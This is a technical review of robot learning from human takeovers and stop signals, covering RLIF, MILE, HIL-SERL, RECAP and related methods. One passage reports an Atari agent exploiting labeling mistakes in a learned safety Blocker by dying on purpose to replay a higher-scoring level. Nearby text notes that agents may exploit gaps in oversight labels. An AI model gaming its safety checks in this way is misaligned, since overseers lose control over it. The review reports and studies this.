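Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with programmed operators at different levels of skill. One group took over according to the model above, which they call value-based intervention, and the other at random moments. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand and making two bodies, a walker and a hopper, move forward. Pen scores are success rates in percent. For the walker and hopper, 100 is the level of a reference expert. Each score is an average over three levels of operator skill, except for behavior cloning, which involves no operator.

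| Task | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 64.8 |

Random takeovers provide corrections but no information about which robot actions were bad, so the gap between the first two columns measures what informative timing adds. The gap is widest when the operator steers badly. On the walker, operators with skill levels of about 110, 70 and 20 produced policies that scored 109, 100 and 103 with value-based timing. With random timing, the scores were 107, 76 and 19, close to the operators' own levels. A robot can therefore outperform a poor operator, but only if the operator takes over at the right moments.

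The hopper result needs another explanation, because even random takeovers by an operator at level 15 led to a score of 75. The training data for that task began with 50 expert runs, all with zero reward, and a takeover penalizes only the robot's own steps. Penalties at random moments would still push the robot away from its own behavior and toward the demonstrations. This probably explains much of the score, and it means some of RLIF's success comes from the demonstrations.

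Another test on the walker varied judgment and steering separately. An operator who steered at level 20 but judged by a value function trained on level-110 data produced a policy that scored 103. An operator who steered at level 110 but judged by a value function trained on level-10 data produced a policy that scored 79. Good judgment made up for poor steering better than the reverse, which is the paper's best support for its opening claim.

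Operators are more likely to take over late than at random. Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated lunar lander, with stop signals that arrived a fixed number of steps late. RLIF succeeded in 62% of runs without a delay, between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 1% with a delay of 32 steps. With a delay that long, the penalty falls most heavily on steps taken long after the mistake. Their own method, which adds a term that keeps the policy close to the one it started from, succeeded in at least 99% of runs at every delay.

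Luo and colleagues' real-robot tests went much better than the lander results would suggest. Guided by wrist cameras, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters. A person supervised with a 3D mouse, and touching the mouse counted as a takeover. Starting from five flawed demonstrations, the arm reached a 100% success rate within six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets. In a second task it learned to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, with 95% success after seven rounds.

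Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the true rate for the peg could be as low as about 86%. Runs lasted at most five seconds, and the operator intervened whenever the policy seemed to be doing less than its best. In such short, closely supervised runs, a step without an intervention is unusually informative, more so than it would be in a ten-minute session at the dishwasher.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, use the correction as well as the takeover. During a takeover, their method trains Q toward +1 for the operator's action and −1 for the action the robot wanted to take. Steps without a takeover have no set target and take their value from the steps that follow. The method trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled one on navigation and person-following tasks within 15 minutes. However, it brings back the assumption that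 the operator acts optimally. As written, the formula also gives a robot step that leads into a takeover nearly the full value of the operator's correction, whereas RLIF would penalize that step. But the method needed less expert intervention than its predecessor in a driving simulation, so the problem may be minor in practice.

### Takeovers as a limit on another goal

A takeover or a stop is weak evidence about what the robot should achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback because they are infrequent and carry little information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a formal reason. A stop compares a run only with its own beginning, so it shows that halting above the glass was at least as good as carrying on, but not whether choosing another slot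 would have been better.

This matters less if the goal comes from somewhere else and interventions only mark what the robot must not do while pursuing it. Let r be the reward for the task, and let i be 1 on a step that draws an intervention and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to combine them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Penalty:} \quad & \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda\, i_t)\Big]\\
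\text{Constraint:} \quad & \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t i_t\Big] \le d
\end{aligned}
$$

A penalty subtracts λ from the reward for each intervention. If each dish earns 0.2 and each takeover subtracts 1, working recklessly raises the arm's total reward whenever it places ten more dishes and causes one more takeover (ignoring the discount). A constraint with d = 0 rules this out, however many more dishes the arm would place. In RLIF the task reward is zero, so the arm has no task reward to gain by accepting takeovers, and the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policy is best. Pronovost and colleagues describe RLIF as pursuing a reward of zero within the limits set by interventions, and note that a designer could add task rewards.

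*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of the constraint version. Its agents learned Atari games by trying to raise the score, while a person blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe" and substituted a safe one. The catastrophes were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The researchers slowed the games down so that the person could check every proposed action before it took effect, as full supervision by exception requires. The dishwasher operator can't do this.

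Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network called the Blocker, which took over from the person after about 4.5 hours. They trained it on every action the person had seen, each labeled as blocked or not blocked, so an action that the person let pass counted as safe. In Pong there were about 166 observations for every catastrophe, so over 99% of the labels came from the person doing nothing.

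The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut deaths per frame by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001.

For comparison, other agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner exceeded anything an agent could win in an episode and should in theory have worked as well as a constraint. In Pong, once an agent rarely entered the forbidden zone, it forgot what it had learned about the penalty and had to try again, which would not weaken a constraint enforced from outside the policy. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

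This approach does depend on the labels. An early Blocker for Road Runner worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. Dying at the right time let it replay the first level, where it scored more than on the second. Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 training frames for labeling mistakes. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, cut the death rate by a factor of 20. They don't report how many of the mistakes were catastrophes that the person had failed to block.

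Collecting the labels also takes more human time as the agent improves. The time needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent has learned to avoid the zone, a catastrophe occurs only once in about 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 catastrophes would take 110 days.

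Later methods require less of the person or treat silence as weaker evidence. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023), the robot receives its task reward but no information about the hazards. The probability of a stop is assumed to be 1 − exp(−αC), where C is the danger the supervisor expects from the robot's policy and α reflects the supervisor's caution. With α = 1, an expected danger of 0.1 leads to a stop about 10% of the time, and a danger of 1 about 63% of the time. The robot records the lack of a stop as "safe-feedback", but because a danger of 1 still goes unstopped 37% of the time, silence lowers the estimated danger only gradually. The robot then subtracts this estimate from its reward, so in practice the learned constraint acts as a penalty.

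*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) also learns an unknown safety limit from sparse feedback and works out which parts of a run were to blame.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, come closest to using the interventions alone. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and ends each one when it becomes unsafe. The software then draws a region around the states where the stops occurred, just wide enough to guarantee that it contains a chosen share, such as 90%, of the states in which the person would stop future runs. The guarantee holds with only about 25 stops. The software doesn't use runs without a stop to set the boundary, but it treats them as safe when helping the robot avoid the region. If a quadcopter's planned path enters the region, a backup controller steers toward states from those earlier runs.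 The method made the quadcopter safer in 30 test flights. The guarantee covers only failures the person would have flagged, and Feldman and colleagues assume that the person flags every failure.

If an operator misses 40% of bad steps at random, the average penalty for a bad step shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but bad steps still score worse than good ones. In Pronovost and colleagues' lander tests, RLIF's success rate fell from 66% to 58% at that miss rate, a difference within the noise. A Blocker trained on the same session would instead get a false "safe" label for each miss, and an agent with another goal may benefit from finding the resulting gaps. Neither approach helps with a fault the operator never objects to. The tilted mug in the dishwasher, for example, would get the best possible reward in RLIF and a "safe" label from a Blocker.

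## The case for modeling the operator's decision

RLIF gives the tilted mug the same credit no matter who was supervising. Other researchers make the credit depend on the operator, which means a learning method needs a model of how the operator decides whether to step in. An operator's inaction is good evidence that the mug was fine if that operator would almost certainly have straightened a tilted mug, but it is hardly any evidence if they seldom look at that part of the rack.

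### What silence is worth

Suppose that 20% of the dishwasher arm's stretches are unacceptable. The operator catches an error only if they are paying attention, can see it and are willing to act. If each of these has a probability of 0.9, they catch 0.9³, or 73%, of the bad stretches, and the miss rate is 27%. They also take over needlessly in 5% of the acceptable stretches. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a silent stretch is bad:

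$$
P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.271}{0.20 \times 0.271 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 6.7\%
$$

Silence has cut the probability from 20% to 6.7%. If the operator is distracted and attends with a probability of only 0.4, it does much less:

| Per 1,000 stretches | Attention 0.9 | Attention 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad stretches without a takeover | 54 | 135 |
| Acceptable stretches without a takeover | 760 | 760 |
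| Share of silent stretches that are bad | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Share of takeovers that interrupt a bad stretch | 78% | 62% |

A takeover remains fairly strong evidence even from the distracted operator, while silence loses most of its value.

Two positions described earlier are special cases of this formula. EIL in effect sets the miss rate to zero, so a silent stretch can't be bad. Ignoring silence is equivalent to assuming that the operator leaves good and bad stretches alone equally often, which keeps the probability at 20%.

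It is easy to read too much into repeated silence. Suppose the arm sets the same mug down the same way five times and the operator never reacts. If each placement gave the operator an independent chance to notice a problem, the probability that the placement is bad would fall to about 0.05%. But an operator who can't see the mug from where they stand won't see it the next time either. If the 10% chance of a blocked view applies to all five placements together, the probability falls only to 3.1%.

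### What the operator expects and what it costs to step in

The 0.9 for willingness to act is a placeholder. *MILE*, by Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık, models the operator's decision instead. In a separate overview, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık objects that methods that attach the same penalty to every intervention lose information about what the person wanted.

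MILE's example is a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Whether the operator steps in depends on what they think the robot will do next, because they have to decide before they see it. It also depends on how bad the result would be, so they are less likely to bother if the jar is plastic. MILE therefore compares the action the operator would take, a_H, with the action they expect from the robot:

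$$
P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a_H) = \Phi\Big(Q(s, a_H) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}\big[Q(s, a')\big] - c\Big)
$$

Q is again expected reward. π̂ is the operator's mental model of the robot, which gives the probability they assign to each action it might take. The difference between the two Q terms is the value gap, or how much better the operator expects to do than the robot. The constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, −1 becomes 16% and 1 becomes 84%), making this a probit model.

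Suppose the robot behaves the same way in two cases, and the value gap is 2 in both. If the operator has to fetch a controller from across the room and c is 3, the probability of a takeover is Φ(−1), or 16%. If the controller is already in their hand and c is 1.5, the probability is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

Silence is therefore weaker evidence of approval when intervening takes more effort. If a robot has a gap of 2 on 20% of steps and a gap of 0 on the rest, the probability that the gap was 2 on a silent step is still 17% for the operator with the distant controller, but 8% for the operator with the controller in hand.

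### Learning the policy and the mental model together

The robot knows neither Q nor what the operator expects of it. Korkmaz and Bıyık do not need to know Q because they assume that the operator chooses actions with a probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference in Q between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. If Q is higher by 2 for one action, the operator would choose it e² (about 7.4) times as often as the other. This lets them write MILE's whole formula in terms of a policy, without a reward function. They use the policy being trained in place of the operator's, and a second neural network in place of the mental model.

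For robots that move continuously, training minimizes two losses with equal weight. The intervention loss compares the predicted probability of a takeover at each step with what the operator did, and trains both networks. The policy loss trains only the policy, to reproduce the operator's corrections. The finished robot uses only the policy.

When the operator doesn't intervene at a step, training lowers the predicted probability of a takeover. It can do this by moving the policy toward what the operator supposedly expected from the robot, or by moving the mental model toward the current policy. Only the change to the policy affects the robot's behavior. The size of the update also depends on c, the effort of intervening. With a gap of 2, the update is about four times as large at c = 1.5 as at c = 3, so the robot learns more from the absence of intervention when intervening is easy.

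IWR and Sirius copy the robot's own action on steps where the operator doesn't intervene. MILE's losses for continuous movement don't include that action. The robot's past behavior affects MILE only through the mental model, which is first trained on recorded runs.

### How well MILE worked

The simulated tests used a lunar lander and an arm that opened a drawer, inserted a peg or pressed a button. A mediocre policy controlled the robot and a better one simulated the operator. After one round of 15 episodes, MILE had the best result on every task, although three imitation methods tied it on the lander and RLIF tied it on the peg. In a longer test on the drawer and the peg, MILE matched the simulated operator's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it.

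Two features of the setup favored MILE. The simulated operator used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, with c tuned to keep interventions below 30% of steps, so MILE's model of the operator was exactly right. The competing methods also started without the demonstrations they normally use. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied demonstrations for the drawer task, the imitation methods became competitive with MILE, though they leveled off at around the simulated operator's success rate.

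A test on a real robot is more persuasive, because the human supervisor doesn't follow the formula. A small arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, starting from a policy that could not do it. A person supervised three runs per round, using a game controller. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds, or 12 runs, while the imitation methods barely improved with the same amount of data.

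Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people aged 20 to 28 to supervise the same task, without telling them how often to intervene. The participants controlled the arm about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. This supports the operator model more directly than the success rates do. However, each participant had already watched three of the robot's runs, so they had a better idea of what it would do than many operators have.

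The paper reports two limits that affect how to interpret silence. The formula uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that the operator's expectations of the robot are accurate. An operator who wrongly trusts the arm to straighten the mug will stay silent, and MILE will count that silence as evidence that the arm was doing well.

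Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) report in *Q-OIL* that takeovers are hard to predict from the current state. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm and tested several operator models on data they had set aside. Of the takeovers predicted by a rule like RLIF's, which looks at how poor the robot's current action is, 11% happened, compared with 8% for random guesses made at the operators' real takeover rate. Even for the best model, which predicts takeovers when progress stalls, only 17.5% of predicted takeovers happened, though it caught 61% of the real ones. They didn't test MILE's formula.

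### Trainers whose silence means "wrong"

Researchers who trained virtual agents with praise and punishment had already faced the problem of interpreting inaction. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) observed that some trainers use a lack of feedback to show whether an action was correct. If a dog trainer gives treats but never scolds, the lack of a treat suggests that the dog did the wrong thing, whereas if the trainer only scolds, the lack of a scolding suggests that it did the right thing.

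Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an action they consider right with probability μ₊, and stays silent about one they consider wrong with probability μ₋. This gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{silent} \mid \text{right}) &= (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_+ + \varepsilon\,\mu_-\\
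P(\text{silent} \mid \text{wrong}) &= \varepsilon\,\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_-
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a virtual dog guesses among four directions, so it is right 25% of the time, and ε is 0.05. A trainer who mostly praises (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9) is silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones, so silence lowers the probability that the dog was right from 25% to 5%. If the trainer mostly punishes, the two values of μ are swapped and silence raises the probability to 67%. If the trainer is equally likely to be silent after right and wrong moves, silence leaves the probability at 25%.

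In two online studies, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats that came from different sides of the screen. Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions by how the trainer had behaved:

| Usual response to right moves | Usual response to wrong moves | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Punishment | 93 |
| Praise | Silence | 125 |
| Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Silence | Silence | 3 |

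Silence reliably meant "right" in only 6 of the 227 sessions. The researchers recruited partly from dog-training groups, which probably raised the number of people who only praised. Paid online workers who trained the same dog combined praise with punishment in 85% of their sessions.

These counts don't apply directly to a robot arm, because its operator usually has no button for praise, which sets μ₊ to 1 in the formulas. As long as the operator judges correctly more often than not, silence is then at least as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so it can't be evidence that the action was wrong. But it can still be almost useless as evidence that the action was right. With μ₋ at 0.9, silence follows 99.5% of right actions and 90.5% of wrong ones.

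A learner can estimate a trainer's habits from the session itself. Once explicit praise and punishment have established what the dog should do in some situations, the learner can check how often the trainer stayed silent when the dog acted rightly or wrongly there, and use that estimate to interpret silence in the rest of the session. In the second volunteer study, a learner that did this learned the task completely in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that ignored silence.

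Loftin and colleagues also measured how an incorrect model of the trainer affects learning. A simulated trainer taught an agent to navigate a grid, and the table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the right behavior.

| Simulated trainer | Learner knows the habit | Learner infers it | Learner ignores silence | Learner assumes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 65 | 69 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
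| Mostly punishes | 51 | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence made learning two to four times slower, whereas misreading it usually prevented learning. Trainers' habits can also change during a session. In the first volunteer study, about 15% of sessions changed category halfway through. One participant let mistakes pass while the dog was new to the task and punished them later, once it should have learned. An estimate of this trainer's habits from the first half of the session would have been wrong for the second half.

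### Doing nothing as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put silence on a more general footing. They treat nearly everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thinks of it that way. To interpret the choice, the robot has to know what the options were and what robot behavior each would have led to. An operator with an off switch has two options. Pressing it freezes the robot where it is, and doing nothing lets the robot finish what it was about to do. The probability of silence is then

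$$
P(\text{silence}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\text{continue})}}{e^{\beta\, r(\text{continue})} + e^{\beta\, r(\text{freeze})}}
$$

where r is the reward the person has in mind and β is how reliably they choose the better option. With β = 1, an operator stays silent 88% of the time if continuing is better than freezing by 2, and 12% of the time if it is worse by 2. With β = 0.1, the figures are 55% and 45%, and silence says little. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and uses Bayes' rule to favor those that make the person's choices likely.

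What the operator's silence about the mug shows depends on what else they could have done. With only an off switch, their alternative was to leave the arm frozen above the rack with the mug in its gripper. Their silence then suggests that a badly placed mug is better than a frozen arm, which was already obvious. If they could also have taken over and straightened the mug, their silence suggests that the placement was nearly as good as what they could have achieved.

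Jeon and colleagues call a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give a meta-choice. In their experiment, a simulated person could either correct a robot's route near lava or turn the robot off. A learner that considered the unused option inferred the reward more accurately. For example, when the person corrected the route instead of turning the robot off, the learner inferred that reaching the goal mattered.

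When continuing and freezing are equally good, the off-switch formula predicts that the operator will press the switch half the time. Real operators usually do nothing when they are indifferent, because doing nothing is easier. MILE accounts for this with an effort term, c. With a gap of 0 and c = 3, the probability of a takeover is about 0.1%. Jeon and colleagues mention that their approach could include effort, but they don't add it.

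### What a wrong operator model costs

All of these methods depend on a model of the operator that is probably wrong in some respect. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model is bad enough, the robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. They tested the effect of wrong assumptions about meta-choices, which are the person's choices of what kind of feedback to give. Assuming that the person weighed up the kinds of feedback, when they actually picked one at random, badly misled the learner. If the person did weigh them up to some extent, overestimating or underestimating how well they did so mattered much less.

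In *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of a person hurt reward inference far more than the person's biases did. The study simulated people with various biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. A robot that knew the bias could often infer the reward well, sometimes better than it could from a rational person. A robot that assumed ordinary random mistakes did much worse, and this loss was larger than the differences between one bias and another.

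The robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes they saw both packs concludes that they like paying more. In simulated grid worlds, some errors of this kind cancelled out on average. In the worst cases, the robot concluded the opposite of the truth, because the best option the person had was the worst of the options the robot thought they had. These tests used demonstrations, but the same error can occur when an operator's controller loses its connection. If the robot assumes the operator could have taken over, it will conclude that they preferred the broken glass to intervening.

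Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small but maliciously chosen bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so even partial improvements to the operator model should make the inferred reward more accurate.

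The choice of operator model also affects which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods with real people supervising and again with simulated operators. HG-DAgger looked better than it should have when the simulated operator reacted to poor individual actions, and HIL-SERL's method improved when takeovers came at random. Only the operator model based on stalled progress gave the same ranking as the real people, although the study had only four people and two tasks. Because rankings depend on the operator model, MILE's wins in simulation are weak evidence.

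### A better robot or a more lenient operator

Even a model of the right form may not have a unique solution. Suppose takeovers at a difficult point in the task fall from 69% to 31% over an afternoon. The robot may have improved, shrinking the value gap in MILE's formula from 2 to 1 while c stayed at 1.5, or the operator may have tired, raising c from 1.5 to 2.5 while the gap stayed at 2. Both explanations give the same probabilities because the formula depends only on the difference between the gap and c.

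Corrections help to some extent because they show what the operator would have done, which limits what the policy can be. But they become scarcer as takeovers do, and a stretch without takeovers has none. MILE avoids the ambiguity by fixing c by hand for each task, so if an operator grows more lenient during training, the method will count the resulting drop in takeovers as improvement by the robot. The chosen values are also hard to interpret. With the settings for the real block task, MILE predicts a takeover on about 24% of steps even if the operator expects the robot to act exactly as they would.

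Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Any behavior is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of how the person makes decisions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the true preferences, because a person who pursues a goal sensibly acts just like one who wants the reverse and always chooses badly, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. More observation can't distinguish them, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behavior.

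Designers of a dishwasher robot can safely assume that the operator doesn't want broken glasses, but that doesn't tell them how far a mug may tilt before this operator intervenes. They need information that doesn't depend on the operator's decision to intervene, such as an inspection of randomly chosen stretches without an intervention. The inspector would expect to find about 7 bad stretches in every 100 with the attentive operator in the first example, and about 15 with the distracted one.

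## The case for ignoring silence and judging behavior by its outcome

When the dishwasher arm has finished, anyone can check whether the mug is upright, regardless of who supervised the session or whether they were paying attention. Some researchers therefore leave steps unlabeled when the operator doesn't intervene. They either train the robot only on the operator's actions or wait for the task's result and judge the robot's own steps by it.

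In simulations by Loftin and colleagues, misreading silence did far more damage than ignoring it. A robot's log rarely contains the information a learner would need to avoid this mistake.

Copying silent steps may also teach less than the amount of data suggests. Suppose that at some point above the rack the arm goes left 70% of the time and right 30%. If nobody intervenes, the log contains the two moves in those proportions, and a policy that copies the log goes left 70% of the time again. In general, when a policy copies actions drawn from itself, the average push on its parameters is zero:

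$$
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0
$$

The proportions change only if takeovers remove some of the moves. If half of the left moves lead to a takeover and the software drops them, 35 left moves remain for every 30 right ones, and the new policy goes left 54% of the time. The information behind that change came from the takeovers, and the silent steps served only as a comparison. Copying steps from older policies also has an effect, but it pulls the robot back toward its earlier behavior.

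### Training on the operator's steps alone

HG-DAgger is the plainest version of this approach. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, wanted better corrections than DAgger provides. DAgger can switch control between the person and the robot at random, which feels to a driver like a lag in the steering and can make the driver overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the driver takes over when the car enters an unsafe region and keeps control until it is safe again. The data added in each round are

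$$
D_i = \{(o_t, a_{H,t}) : \text{the human has control at step } t\}
$$

where o is what the robot observes and a_H is the human's action. Silent steps never enter the training set.

Kelly and colleagues do make an assumption about silence. They describe the operator as taking over whenever the car leaves a "permitted set" of states, which is close to EIL's good-enough region. They use this assumption for a separate warning signal rather than for training the policy. The signal is based on how much several copies of the policy disagree about the next action. The software records this disagreement at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the values to get a threshold. In simulation, cars that started below the threshold collided one-twelfth as often per meter as cars that started above it.

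The driving task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started with 10,000 expert steps and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and behavior cloning's had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little data from the car for statistical significance. None of the three methods copied the robot's own steps, so the test doesn't show whether doing so would have helped. A later study by Li and colleagues provides better evidence for discarding the robot's steps, because adding them lowered success rates in simulation.

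IWR kept silent steps mainly to make training stable. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead get stability by freezing a large pretrained model and training a small module, using only takeover steps, to add corrections to its actions. With two hours of human data, the success rate of the model π0.5 at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, higher than with HG-DAgger or HIL-SERL.

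The module's training target is the operator's action minus the frozen model's action. Guo and colleagues prove that if the module also receives the frozen model's action as an input, the problem becomes ordinary behavior cloning. The module can cancel that action, and it then has to learn the operator's entire movement from a handful of takeovers, so they withhold the input. Discarding silent steps still leaves the module with few examples of situations that need no correction.

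### A success detector as the judge

HIL-SERL keeps the steps in which the operator did not intervene, but ignores the lack of intervention when assigning rewards. Jianlan Luo, who also led the work on RLIF, replaced RLIF's penalty for takeovers with a reward for finishing the task. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) first train a success detector for each task, typically on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the detector classifies the outcome as a success and 0 otherwise.

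The software keeps two stores of data. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and adds only the steps where the operator takes over. The second holds every step from training, including takeovers. Each training batch draws half of its steps from each store. For the dishwasher session, silent steps would be 90% of the second store and so 45% of each batch.

The value function learns from these steps, but the policy doesn't copy them. The reward for success is passed backward to earlier steps, as RLIF does with its penalty. With a discount of 0.99, a robot step 50 steps before a success can have a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The same step in a run that never succeeds has a value close to 0, even if the operator watched the whole run without intervening.

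Luo and colleagues tested this on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, though its true success rate could be as low as about 97%. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. The imitation baselines succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. On two tasks the baseline was plain behavior cloning, because interventions were impractical. On the ten tasks where it was HG-DAgger, trained with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions, the average was 54.2%.

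| Task | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time | HIL-SERL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Cable clipping | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard assembly | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt assembly | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

An operator has little reason to take over from a robot that is merely slow, so a method that learns only from takeovers gets little signal to speed up. HIL-SERL uses a discounted reward, which is worth more the sooner it arrives, so its policies became faster without operators having to intervene when they were slow.

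The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the silent steps, because HIL-SERL also replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. The method still needs the operator. Without corrections, its success rate fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, even with ten times as many demonstrations. Other researchers had less success with HIL-SERL in *UniIntervene++*, where it averaged 84% on five different tasks with a human intervention rate of 54%.

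### Scoring each second of a run

An espresso run can last 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps at 50 steps a second, and a single verdict at the end gives little information about any one of them. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, uses a learned value function to spread the verdict over the run. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call their method RECAP. It has four steps:

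1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and makes corrections.
2. Every step costs 1 point, and a failure costs a large extra amount. The value function V learns to predict the remaining total, which in a successful run is minus the number of steps left.
3. The software compares the prediction at each step with the prediction 50 steps, or one second, later. The difference gives the advantage of the robot's action:

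$$
A_t = -50 + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)
$$

4. Steps with an advantage above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, it receives the positive label.

Suppose V predicts that 600 steps remain. If it predicts 520 a second later, the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, and A is +30. If it predicts 580, A is −30. (The actual software rescales these values.)

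Operator corrections always get the positive label, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always correct well. The label for the robot's own steps depends on their advantage. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's data counts as positive, and 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts. RECAP therefore labels more than half of the robot's behavior negative, including behavior that no operator would interrupt. EIL would label nearly all of it good enough. Amin and colleagues' practical reason for scoring it this way is that corrections can fix large mistakes, but even expert operators can't use them to improve subtle things like overall speed.

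On espresso making and folding varied laundry, training on data from the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

In the T-shirt and shorts task, the policy improved by learning from outcomes without operator corrections. The researchers used no corrections because the policy worked almost as fast as the people who had demonstrated the task, which made it hard to correct. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. On the same data, a weighted form of imitation based on the same value function produced much slower policies.

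The evidence from another experiment is less clear. The robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and its success rate reached 97%. The main text describes this as learning "without any intervention data", but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones.

### Credit for a rescue

Outcome scoring can credit the arm for a success the operator produced. Suppose the arm lowers a plate toward the glass, and the operator takes over and puts the plate in a free slot. The detector registers success 80 steps after the arm's mistake. If the value function passes this reward back through the takeover, the mistake gets a value of 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.45, although the arm would have broken the glass on its own.

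In theory, HIL-SERL's algorithm avoids this, because it estimates the next state's value from the action the robot would take there, not the one the operator took. But the takeover prevented the collision, so the log has no example of it. The value function has to estimate the result of the robot's action from the nearest recorded actions, which are the operator's successful ones. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because such takeovers inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable. They also report using long interventions early in training, when the policy can do little by itself, so the advice is hard to follow completely.

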